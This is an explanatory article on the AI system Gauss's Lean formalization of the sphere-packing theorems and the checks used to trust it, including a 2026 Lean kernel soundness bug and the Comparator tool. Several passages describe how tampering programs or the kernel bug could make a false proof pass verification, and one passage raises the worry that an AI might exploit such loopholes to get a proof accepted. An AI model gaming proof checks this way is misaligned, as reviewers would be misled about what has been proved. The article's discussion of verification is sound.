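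The search for metaprogramming hacks is necessary because Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean compiles them. Most of these programs are harmless, including procedures like `omega`. But a program could also change how Lean interprets a piece of notation, so that the theorem on the screen is not the one Lean has proved. Or it could put a theorem into Lean's memory without sending it to the kernel. lean4checker is meant to catch this second trick. It passes the contents of the compiled files through the kernel again in a fresh process, where the interfering program is no longer active.

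Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles, which can be hard to check. When he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he could make no claim about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM. The sphere-packing code is about 65 times shorter than the Fermat code. The human team must have had compiled files for dimension 8, since lean4checker needs them.

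One also has to compile the right version. On 26 February, three days after the announcement, Martin Dvořák pointed out in Hariharan's thread that the main theorem on the project's main branch still ended in `sorry`, so compiling that branch did not verify the theorem. The complete proof was in a separate contribution, number 341, which the maintainers had not merged.

None of these checks has a published counterpart for dimension 24.

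| Check | Dimension 8 | Dimension 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof without `sorry` | Reported by the maintainers and Math, Inc. | Reported by the maintainers and Math, Inc. |
| Definitions unchanged | Checked by the maintainers | No separate report; the Leech lattice is a new definition |
| Standard axioms only | Checked by the maintainers | No separate report |
| Search for metaprogramming tricks | Cursory | No separate report |
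| Manual checks and lean4checker | Done by Renshaw | No separate report |

Someone may still have run these checks. Math, Inc. or the maintainers very probably listed the axioms, since that takes a single command. The company also has little to gain from a false claim about public code. But most of the documented scrutiny concerns the shorter and easier of the two proofs.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

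All of these checks assume that the kernel works, and in July 2026 it turned out to have a serious bug. skybrian's Tildes thread *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the chronology from Leonardo de Moura's August account. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a sorry-free "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. (The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and replace it by 3n + 1 when it is an odd number n.) Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that has no proof in a consistent system. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

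The bug concerned inductive types, whose definitions list the ways to build their members. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. A nested inductive type appears inside another type in its own definition, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. The release notes for Lean 4.32.2 trace the problem to nested types with a phantom parameter, one that the type takes but never uses (Lean, 2026). The kernel failed to check the types of some expressions in such definitions. A malicious program could exploit this to make the kernel accept `False`, from which every statement follows.

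Most of the checks in the table would have missed such a proof. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, the resulting proof of `False` depends on no axioms, so Lean's axiom list would look normal. lean4checker would also miss it, because it uses the same kernel. The bug affected every Lean version before 4.32.2, including 4.28.0, which Gauss's 8-dimensional proof used.

It is very unlikely that Gauss's proofs exploit this bug. Nobody triggers it by accident while writing about modular forms. The published example pads two expressions until they have the same hash, the short code by which the kernel recognizes expressions it has seen before. An AI system under pressure to get a proof accepted might conceivably look for such a loophole, and Buzzard mentions this worry as one reason people give for distrusting Lean proofs. But Gauss would have had to find the bug half a year before anyone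 reported it, and hide the program needed to exploit it from the people who searched for one. Since the theorem has a published proof, an exploit could only have concealed a gap in Gauss's version.

Checking both proofs again with a repaired kernel would be a better answer than any such argument. The maintainers' review took place months before the bug was discovered, and no later recheck of either theorem appears to have been published.

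*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) had identified nested inductive types as a weak point two years earlier. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. Carneiro had also proved that Lean 3's logic is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when any finite number of inaccessible cardinals is added, a mild strengthening that few mathematicians would object to. Lean 4 extended the kernel, partly for speed, and the new features introduced several soundness bugs. Nested inductive types changed the theory enough that the old consistency proof no longer applied directly.

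The paper recommends writing independent versions of the kernel, so that a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in another. Carneiro's own version, written in Lean, can check all of mathlib and takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the original. By June 2026, a presentation from Lean (2026) listed two further kernels written in Rust, nanoda and nanobruijn, and a website where anyone can submit another.

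Checking a proof with two kernels is much safer than using one, but it isn't an absolute guarantee. Nanoda did not have the July bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both at once. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug only shortly before. In September, Lean (2026) reported that version 4.34.0 fixed three soundness issues that AI systems had found in adversarial testing. Kernels now get far more adversarial scrutiny than they did when Gauss wrote its proofs.

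### Comparator and Palomar

Lean's *Comparator* combines most of these precautions in one tool. It takes two files, a challenge that the reader trusts and a solution that the reader does not. The challenge contains the definitions and the statement, with a `sorry` for the proof. For the 24-dimensional theorem it could consist of the definitions of packing and density and these lines:

```lean
theorem packing_constant_24 : SpherePackingConstant 24 =
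    ENNReal.ofReal (Real.pi ^ 12 / Nat.factorial 12) := by
  sorry
```

`ENNReal.ofReal` only converts a real number into the type `ℝ≥0∞`. The Leech lattice does not appear in the challenge, so a reader could ignore its definition along with the rest of the 200,000 lines.

Comparator then works through the following steps.

1. It compiles each file in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a malicious program can do little harm, and exports the result.
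2. It confirms that everything the statement depends on is identical in the two files.
3. It confirms that the proof uses only the axioms the reader has allowed.
4. It passes the whole solution through Lean's kernel and, if the reader wishes, through nanoda as well.

The July bug also got past Comparator because it was in the kernel itself. According to Lean's release notes, some of the other soundness bugs also affect Comparator unless it is used with an external checker such as nanoda.

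A challenge may leave a definition open for the solution to fill in, but then a person has to inspect the answer. Comparator's documentation gives the example of a challenge that asks for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, where the intended answer is "true" or "false". A solution can meet this request by giving the Riemann hypothesis itself. If the definition of the Leech packing were left open, a solution could supply any packing of greatest density, and the theorem would again be no more than Groemer's.

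In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a public registry built around this tool. A submission consists of a challenge file, a solution and a description in ordinary language, all tied to a fixed snapshot of the code. Comparator checks that the solution proves exactly what the challenge states. A language model then checks whether the description appears to match the challenge, which is Buzzard's first question. Tao stresses that these checks fall well short of peer review. No machine can settle conclusively whether the formal and informal statements match, so a favourable answer from a language model is useful evidence but does not replace a human reader.

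The registry accepts old results as well as new ones, and Tao tested it with his formalization of Sendov's conjecture. The sphere-packing theorems do not appear in his announcement, and there is no sign that anyone has registered them since. Registering the dimension-24 result would be especially worthwhile, because it would record the exact statement, the list of axioms and the Lean version in one place.

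### The theorem and the published proof

If the 24-dimensional theorem is stated correctly in Lean and every kernel accepts its proof, then no packing in 24 dimensions is denser than the Leech packing. This does not show that the proof in the 2016 paper is correct, because the same theorem can be proved in a different way.

In dimension 8, the formal proof was never meant to follow Viazovska's paper throughout, since the blueprint uses Lee's proof of the inequalities. If one of the numerical intervals in her proof had been slightly wrong, a Lean proof that followed the blueprint would not have shown it. Hariharan and colleagues acknowledge that the project was not set up to verify the whole original argument. They call the formal proof correct, and explain in a footnote that they mean Lean's kernel has verified it. How closely Gauss followed even the blueprint is "still being investigated"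 because there is so much code, and they may still replace parts of the code with new proofs.

The question is more open in dimension 24, where there was no blueprint and we don't know how Gauss proved the three inequalities. A formal proof can still certify parts of a paper. If the Lean code contains a statement equivalent to Lemma A.2, with the right definitions of φ and ψ_S, then Lemma A.2 is true, whatever method Gauss used to prove it. The same goes for the eigenfunction property and the values of f. To find out how much of the paper is certified this way, someone would have to look for each lemma's counterpart in the code.

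Some of the paper's claims may have no counterpart in the Lean formalization because an upper bound on density doesn't require them. These include the uniqueness result and the values of two rational Taylor coefficients that Cohn and Miller had first found numerically. A complete formal proof of optimality could therefore leave a misprint in either fraction undetected.

This matters less than it did for Hales's proof of Kepler's conjecture. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) recounts that the main paper appeared in 2005 with a caveat from the referees, who had not been able to certify it completely. The formal proof, finished in August 2014, provided the certainty that refereeing had not. The 24-dimensional proof did not have this problem. It is short, its computer calculations are easy to repeat, and by 2026 specialists had been reading and teaching it for almost ten years.

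De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians gain confidence in a theorem by reading, doubting, simplifying and teaching its proof, which exposes errors. They thought formal verification of programs could never provide the same confidence, because nobody would read the results. Proof assistants have since weakened that conclusion, because a kernel checks every step mechanically. But the 1979 description fits the sphere-packing code well, since hardly anyone has read Gauss's proof, although mathematicians have studied the published one closely.

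Renshaw proposed a remedy on 24 February, the day after the 8-dimensional announcement. He suggested that the leaders of the sphere-packing project might write a commentary on Gauss's proof, like those chess experts had written on the games of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program.

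## Clean-up, credit and debate since March 2026

The maintainers of the human project accepted Gauss's 8-dimensional proof as correct but did not merge it into their code. In its account of the episode, the Sphere Packing Project praises the code's scale and mathematical sophistication but says it is "still not quite where we'd like it to be". David Loeffler, who had worked with the team on modular forms, calls the quality "not brilliant (but not terrible either)" in *Formalizing modular forms* (2026).

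### Why correct code can be hard to reuse

Lean's kernel checks whether a proof is valid, but a valid proof can still be hard for other people to use. Hariharan and colleagues found that Gauss often repeated a pattern of reasoning where a person would have stated it as a lemma. Other projects can't cite the repeated reasoning as they could a lemma, and anyone who finds a better argument has to change every copy. Proofs that run to hundreds of lines take longer to compile, and they are harder to repair when a mathlib update breaks them, because somebody has to work out what all those lines were for.

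Gauss also re-proved facts that mathlib already had, such as the Fourier transform of a Gaussian of one particular width. The general formula, with its factor $z^{-d/2}$, covers every width and works in both 8 and 24 dimensions. A special case helps with a single calculation, and people who come across it later have to work out that they don't need it.

A subtler problem was that most of Gauss's new definitions had no API, the set of basic lemmas that lets later Lean proofs use a defined object without unfolding its definition. For example, `bContourWeight` is a name for $e^{\pi i u z}$, and proofs can use it only by replacing it with the formula. In Hariharan's discussion thread, Buzzard remarked that such definitions may help to organize a file but in some sense make life worse. Birkbeck joked that an AI may not mind unfolding definitions all the time. For people, it makes the code harder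 to maintain. If forty proofs unfold a definition, anyone who changes it may have to repair all forty, whereas if those proofs relied on five basic lemmas, only the lemmas would need attention.

Birkbeck found one definition, the cusp width, for which Gauss had written some basic lemmas. The cusp width is the smallest whole-number shift of z that belongs to a given group (2 for Γ(2), for example). Gauss's version applied only to groups of matrices with whole-number entries, but mathlib already had a more general one that allows real entries. Birkbeck thought AI systems still had difficulty working more generally than their current goal required.

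There was an exception, the theorem that the modular forms of a given weight for a group such as Γ(2) make up a finite-dimensional space. Textbooks often prove this with heavy machinery from geometry. Loeffler describes a shorter way that uses only what the human team had proved about the full group of whole-number matrices with determinant 1:

1. Let Γ be a subgroup of index d, so that the full group splits into d shifted copies of Γ. Take a form f of weight k for Γ and multiply together its d transforms, one for each copy.
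2. The product is a modular form of weight kd for the full group. Unless it is zero, its q-series has to start no later than $q^{kd/12}$.
3. If too many of the first coefficients of f vanished, the product would start later than that, so it would be zero and f would be too. The first ⌊kd/12⌋ + 1 coefficients therefore determine f, and the dimension of the space is at most that number.

Γ(2) has index 6, so the space of modular forms of weight 14 has dimension at most 14 × 6/12 + 1 = 8, which is also the number of theta products that the 24-dimensional function ψ_I comes from. In April 2026 Loeffler's own Lean version of this argument was still unfinished, while Gauss's code contained a complete proof that the spaces are finite-dimensional for all the groups in question.

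The pass that shortened Gauss's code removed that theorem because the 8-dimensional result doesn't need it. Birkbeck noticed, and Poiroux restored it within an hour. A program that tries to shorten the proof of one theorem can be expected to delete whatever that theorem doesn't use, including results that a library should keep for other theorems.

This helps to explain why the maintainers found compressing the code harder than generating it. While writing proofs, Gauss could use Lean to check whether each attempt had succeeded. No program can similarly check whether a lemma has the right generality, a definition is worth having, or a reader can follow the argument. Line counts are a poor measure of these qualities, as the deleted theorem shows. Changes can also break proofs in distant files, so whoever makes them needs to understand more than the lines being changed. Hariharan and colleagues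 conclude that the next frontier in autoformalization is producing high-quality, reusable code.

### Merging in pieces

On 24 February, the day after the announcement for dimension 8, Hariharan set out a plan in *Weekly Packathons @ CMU*, a thread he had started the previous autumn (Hariharan, 2025). Gauss's contribution, number 341, was too long to merge, so the maintainers marked it as a draft so that nobody would merge it by accident. Under the plan, Math, Inc. would divide it into three smaller drafts. Birkbeck would review the one on modular forms, Hariharan the one on the magic function and Lee the one on the inequalities.

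Volunteers would pick individual theorems from these drafts, clean up the proofs and submit them separately; the drafts themselves would not go into the project either. Gauss would be listed as co-author unless the volunteers had discarded its work entirely. Each submission could have at most 1,000 lines and preferably only a few hundred. Hariharan also planned to revisit earlier submissions and merge them instead of Gauss's version wherever they were better.

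Birkbeck had put the contribution at about 50,000 lines. That would take at least 50 submissions at the upper limit of 1,000 lines each, or about 170 at 300 lines each, though cleaning should reduce the total.

Two days later Poiroux reported that even the division into three was difficult. The parts depended on one another, and Gauss had written them for a newer version of Lean than the project used. Gauss's files also used Lean's module system, so they could not import files that didn't use it. Poiroux suggested either making the three drafts as independent as possible, with placeholders for whatever they needed from each other, or stacking them so that each built on the one before.

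Placeholders work well for theorems, because other proofs can rely on a statement whose proof is `sorry`, but badly for definitions, because nobody can prove anything useful about an object whose definition is missing. Stacking submissions avoids this problem but forces the reviewers to finish modular forms before they can merge anything else. Birkbeck wanted as many small submissions as possible and expected that some would have to be stacked.

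Neither the maintainers nor Math, Inc. appears to have published a count of what has been through this process. The 8-dimensional clean-up seems to have been far from complete for much of 2026. Hariharan and colleagues, writing after Avigad's March essay, call contribution 341 an "archived artifact" and say the clean-up is in progress. They say that a separate contribution, 331, "will" prove the two inequalities by Lee's argument, although Gauss had already proved both. The construction of $E_2$ is in mathlib, but people wrote it, not Gauss.

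The headline of Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Claimed to Verify a Proof; A Ph.D. Student Says Work Remains* (2026) indicates that the project was still unfinished in September. The word "claimed" is misleading, since Lean had accepted the proof months earlier and the maintainers had checked it.

There is no sign that any of the 24-dimensional code has entered the project or mathlib. The February plan covers only contribution 341, which contains the 8-dimensional proof. Cleaning up that proof may make the 24-dimensional one harder to maintain, because Gauss built the 24-dimensional proof on top of it. Whenever the maintainers replace one of Gauss's lemmas with a more general one, someone has to adapt the 24-dimensional code or leave it tied to the old version, which still proves the theorem but is a poor basis for further work.

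### Surprise, a student's thesis and shared credit

Hariharan told Scientific American, "It was our project; we put a lot of work into it." He and his colleagues had intended part of the formalization to become a student's undergraduate thesis. "AI is disruptive," he said. Poiroux replied that, in the excitement, Math, Inc. had not fully considered the consequences. He said he understood why the company might seem to have kept its progress secret on purpose, and promised that it would be more careful.

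The thesis shows how Math, Inc.'s silence caused practical harm beyond discourtesy. The project published its open tasks so that people could reserve one and work on it without duplicating anyone else's effort. A gap in the proof was useful to a student because it was still open. A company that fills all the gaps in private takes away those opportunities without giving anyone a chance to plan around it. A short message in December would have taken the company little effort and let the team choose another thesis topic or ask Math, Inc. to leave some tasks alone.

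Avigad describes two worries that the team had before the announcement. The first was that Math, Inc. would present the result as a success for AI alone, although it depended on almost two years of planning and writing by people who were mostly early in their careers. The second, which he considers more serious, was that the company would declare the project finished, leaving little incentive for anyone to improve the code.

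The company dealt with the first worry reasonably well. It made the 8-dimensional announcement jointly with the maintainers and credits them in its own text with the blueprint and the definitions. Poiroux is also a co-author of the maintainers' paper. Lichtman (2026) writes in *Scaling up autoformalization*, an abstract for a talk in March, that Gauss "assisted" the team led by Viazovska and Hariharan in dimension 8. Lichtman also writes that Gauss formalized dimension 24 "end-to-end", a description that gives no credit to the people whose definitions and theory Gauss built on.

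The exact division of work between people and Gauss is harder to establish. Eric Wieser asked Poiroux about it on the day of the 8-dimensional announcement. Poiroux answered that people had asked Gauss to move to the newer version of Lean, adopt the module system and correct the `norm_numI` tool, but had given no mathematical hints and had not adjusted the blueprint. He said he had resolved conflicts with the project's latest version himself. When Wieser asked for a record separating these changes from Gauss's, Poiroux identified the version Gauss had started from but said he could share no history beyond that. There seems to be no similar exchange about the 24-dimensional run.

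### What the proof was for

Avigad calls the formalization, on its own, "close to worthless", because nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem. A long proof aimed at a single theorem adds little to the understanding and the library the participants wanted. He calls what happened "drive-by proving", a phrase he borrows from Matt Ballard.

Math, Inc. calls the same work "a historic achievement in autoformalization" and emphasizes its speed and scale. Lichtman says that Gauss's code output grew by three orders of magnitude in a year. The line counts in the company's announcement grew only 57-fold between June 2025 and February 2026, so he may have been counting something else.

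The two sides disagree less about the long term. Math, Inc. writes that a proof that compiles "is not the end of the story" and that organizing and maintaining formal mathematics will be harder. It promises to keep working with the maintainers so that Gauss's code stays usable, and presents Gauss's own clean-up as a first step. The company expects formal mathematics to speed up research by making known results easy to search and combine, which requires much the same kind of library that the human team wanted.

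"Close to worthless" is too harsh, even by Avigad's own standard. Gauss's proof closed the gap at the eigenfunction property, suggested a method that the team wants to generalize, and supplied the finite-dimensionality theorem. The run also produced a first formal proof of the 24-dimensional result, and people can now improve that proof. Hales, who spent years on the formal proof of his own theorem, says he values mathematics for its consistency and reliability. On that view, a checked proof has some value even when nobody doubts the theorem.

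Avigad's point about incentives is stronger. Cleaning up a proof after the news has reported it brings little recognition, and can take longer than producing the proof did. The maintainers of the dimension 8 code have a stake in it and have kept working on it. Dimension 24 had no human team with a blueprint, a plan for a library or a thesis that depended on the result, so Gauss didn't take anyone's project by finishing the proof, but this also means that nobody has an obvious reason to clean it up.

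In the essay, Avigad also sets the episode beside a February 2026 test in which Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, correctly solved six of ten unpublished research problems. He expects that AI will soon prove theorems better than people, and asks what mathematicians will then be for. He argues that universities employ them partly because some students enjoy mathematics and partly because engineers and others need to learn it, and that AI threatens both reasons. It doesn't reassure him that chess professionals survive although computers play better, because schools don't require children to play chess and few people make a living teaching it.

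He argues that mathematicians should "own" AI, meaning that they should use it, help shape it and teach students to use it well. But the sphere-packing team was already using AI and working with AI companies, and Math, Inc. still finished the proof without telling anyone. Willingness to use AI evidently gives mathematicians little say over how companies use it. The maintainers had some influence because the company wanted their cooperation for its announcement and, at least at first, for dimension 24.

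### Verification and canonisation

In August 2026 Hariharan gave a lecture at the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research that distinguished verification from canonisation. One part was titled "Canonising a Verification: The Sphere Packing Project". Gauss's proof is the verification, since it establishes that the theorem follows from the definitions. Canonisation would turn that proof into a standard body of code that other people can build on, or in the words of the maintainers' paper, one that is "readable, maintainable, and reusable".

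The distinction between verification and canonisation removes much of the apparent contradiction between Math, Inc. and the maintainers. The company was right that Gauss had finished the verification, and the maintainers were right that a large part of their project remained. In dimension 24, a verification exists but canonisation has hardly begun. The verification is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the Leech lattice is optimal, but a mathematician who wants to use the 24-dimensional magic function in another Lean proof needs the canonisation.

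The last part of the lecture is called "Towards Autocanonisation", which presumably means having AI do the clean-up too. Plans for formalization on a much larger scale will depend on this. On 8 September, Lichtman announced the Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which according to Hales aims to translate "all known math into formal code". Lichtman asked people to imagine the next trillion lines. That is 400,000 times the size of Mathlib, which has about 2.5 million lines, and far more than people could review by hand.

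Gauss's own clean-up was an early test of the idea, with mixed results. Gauss cut the code to less than half its peak size, but the maintainers still wanted people to generalize, reorganize and shorten what they received. Math, Inc. has also released an open-source tool, OpenGauss, but has published no evidence that it can produce code to mathlib's standard.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

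In March, Lichtman called the 24-dimensional proof "the single largest Lean proof in history". It was no longer the largest by 4 September, when Anthropic announced its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, needed only limited human guidance for a task people had expected to take years. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) says that one researcher directed dozens of agents.

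Axiom Math then formalized the classification of finite simple groups in October, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by its staff, completed the work in 24 days.

| | Sphere packing, dimension 24 | Fermat's Last Theorem | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published proof | 12 pages | 129 pages | about 15,000 pages |
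| Time | two weeks | 11 days | 24 days |
| Agents | undisclosed | dozens | dozens |
| People's part during the run | undisclosed | one researcher directed the agents | staff directed the agents |
| Lean code | about 120,000 lines | 13 million lines | more than 250,000 lines imported by the file with the statement |

These projects make it much less likely that Gauss's success was a fluke peculiar to sphere packing. Other companies have since used other systems to formalize much longer proofs, and Hales lists further examples, including a Meta group's formalization of large parts of 26 textbooks. Gauss's run was remarkable in February, but similar formalizations became fairly common within the year, and it now looks small beside these later ones.

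The times are a poor measure of how hard each proof was. Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem took less time than formalizing a 12-page paper, because the time depends on how many agents work in parallel and how capable they are. Anthropic's run came about half a year after Gauss's, long enough for the underlying models to improve considerably. Without knowing how much computing each run used, nobody can say which system was more efficient.

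The sphere-packing formalization has about 10,000 lines of Lean per page of the paper, compared with about 100,000 per page for the Fermat proof. Part of the difference must come from what the papers leave out. The Fermat proof can rely on decades of number theory that Lean lacks, whereas Gauss already had the Cohn–Elkies bound and a finished 8-dimensional proof. Editing also affects the ratio, since the 24-dimensional part had perhaps 35,000 lines per page before Gauss compressed it.

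Companies also handle their code differently. Gauss extended a project whose maintainers want to merge the new code piece by piece. Axiom's proof is in Tau Ceti, which Xena describes as an AI-generated library. A separate library avoids the queue for human review, but people then have to decide whether to trust its definitions. For sphere packing, human-written definitions of packings and density had largely settled that question before Gauss began.

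The case for formal proof is also stronger in some later projects. Axiom found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments for the classification, which are too long for almost anyone to read in full. OpenAI released a Lean proof with its September result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, before any outside mathematician had had time to study the result. Avigad's objection that correctness was never in doubt would be weak in either case. But it applies to the 24-dimensional theorem almost as well as to the 8-dimensional one, and in its announcement Math, Inc. reported no error in the 2016 paper.
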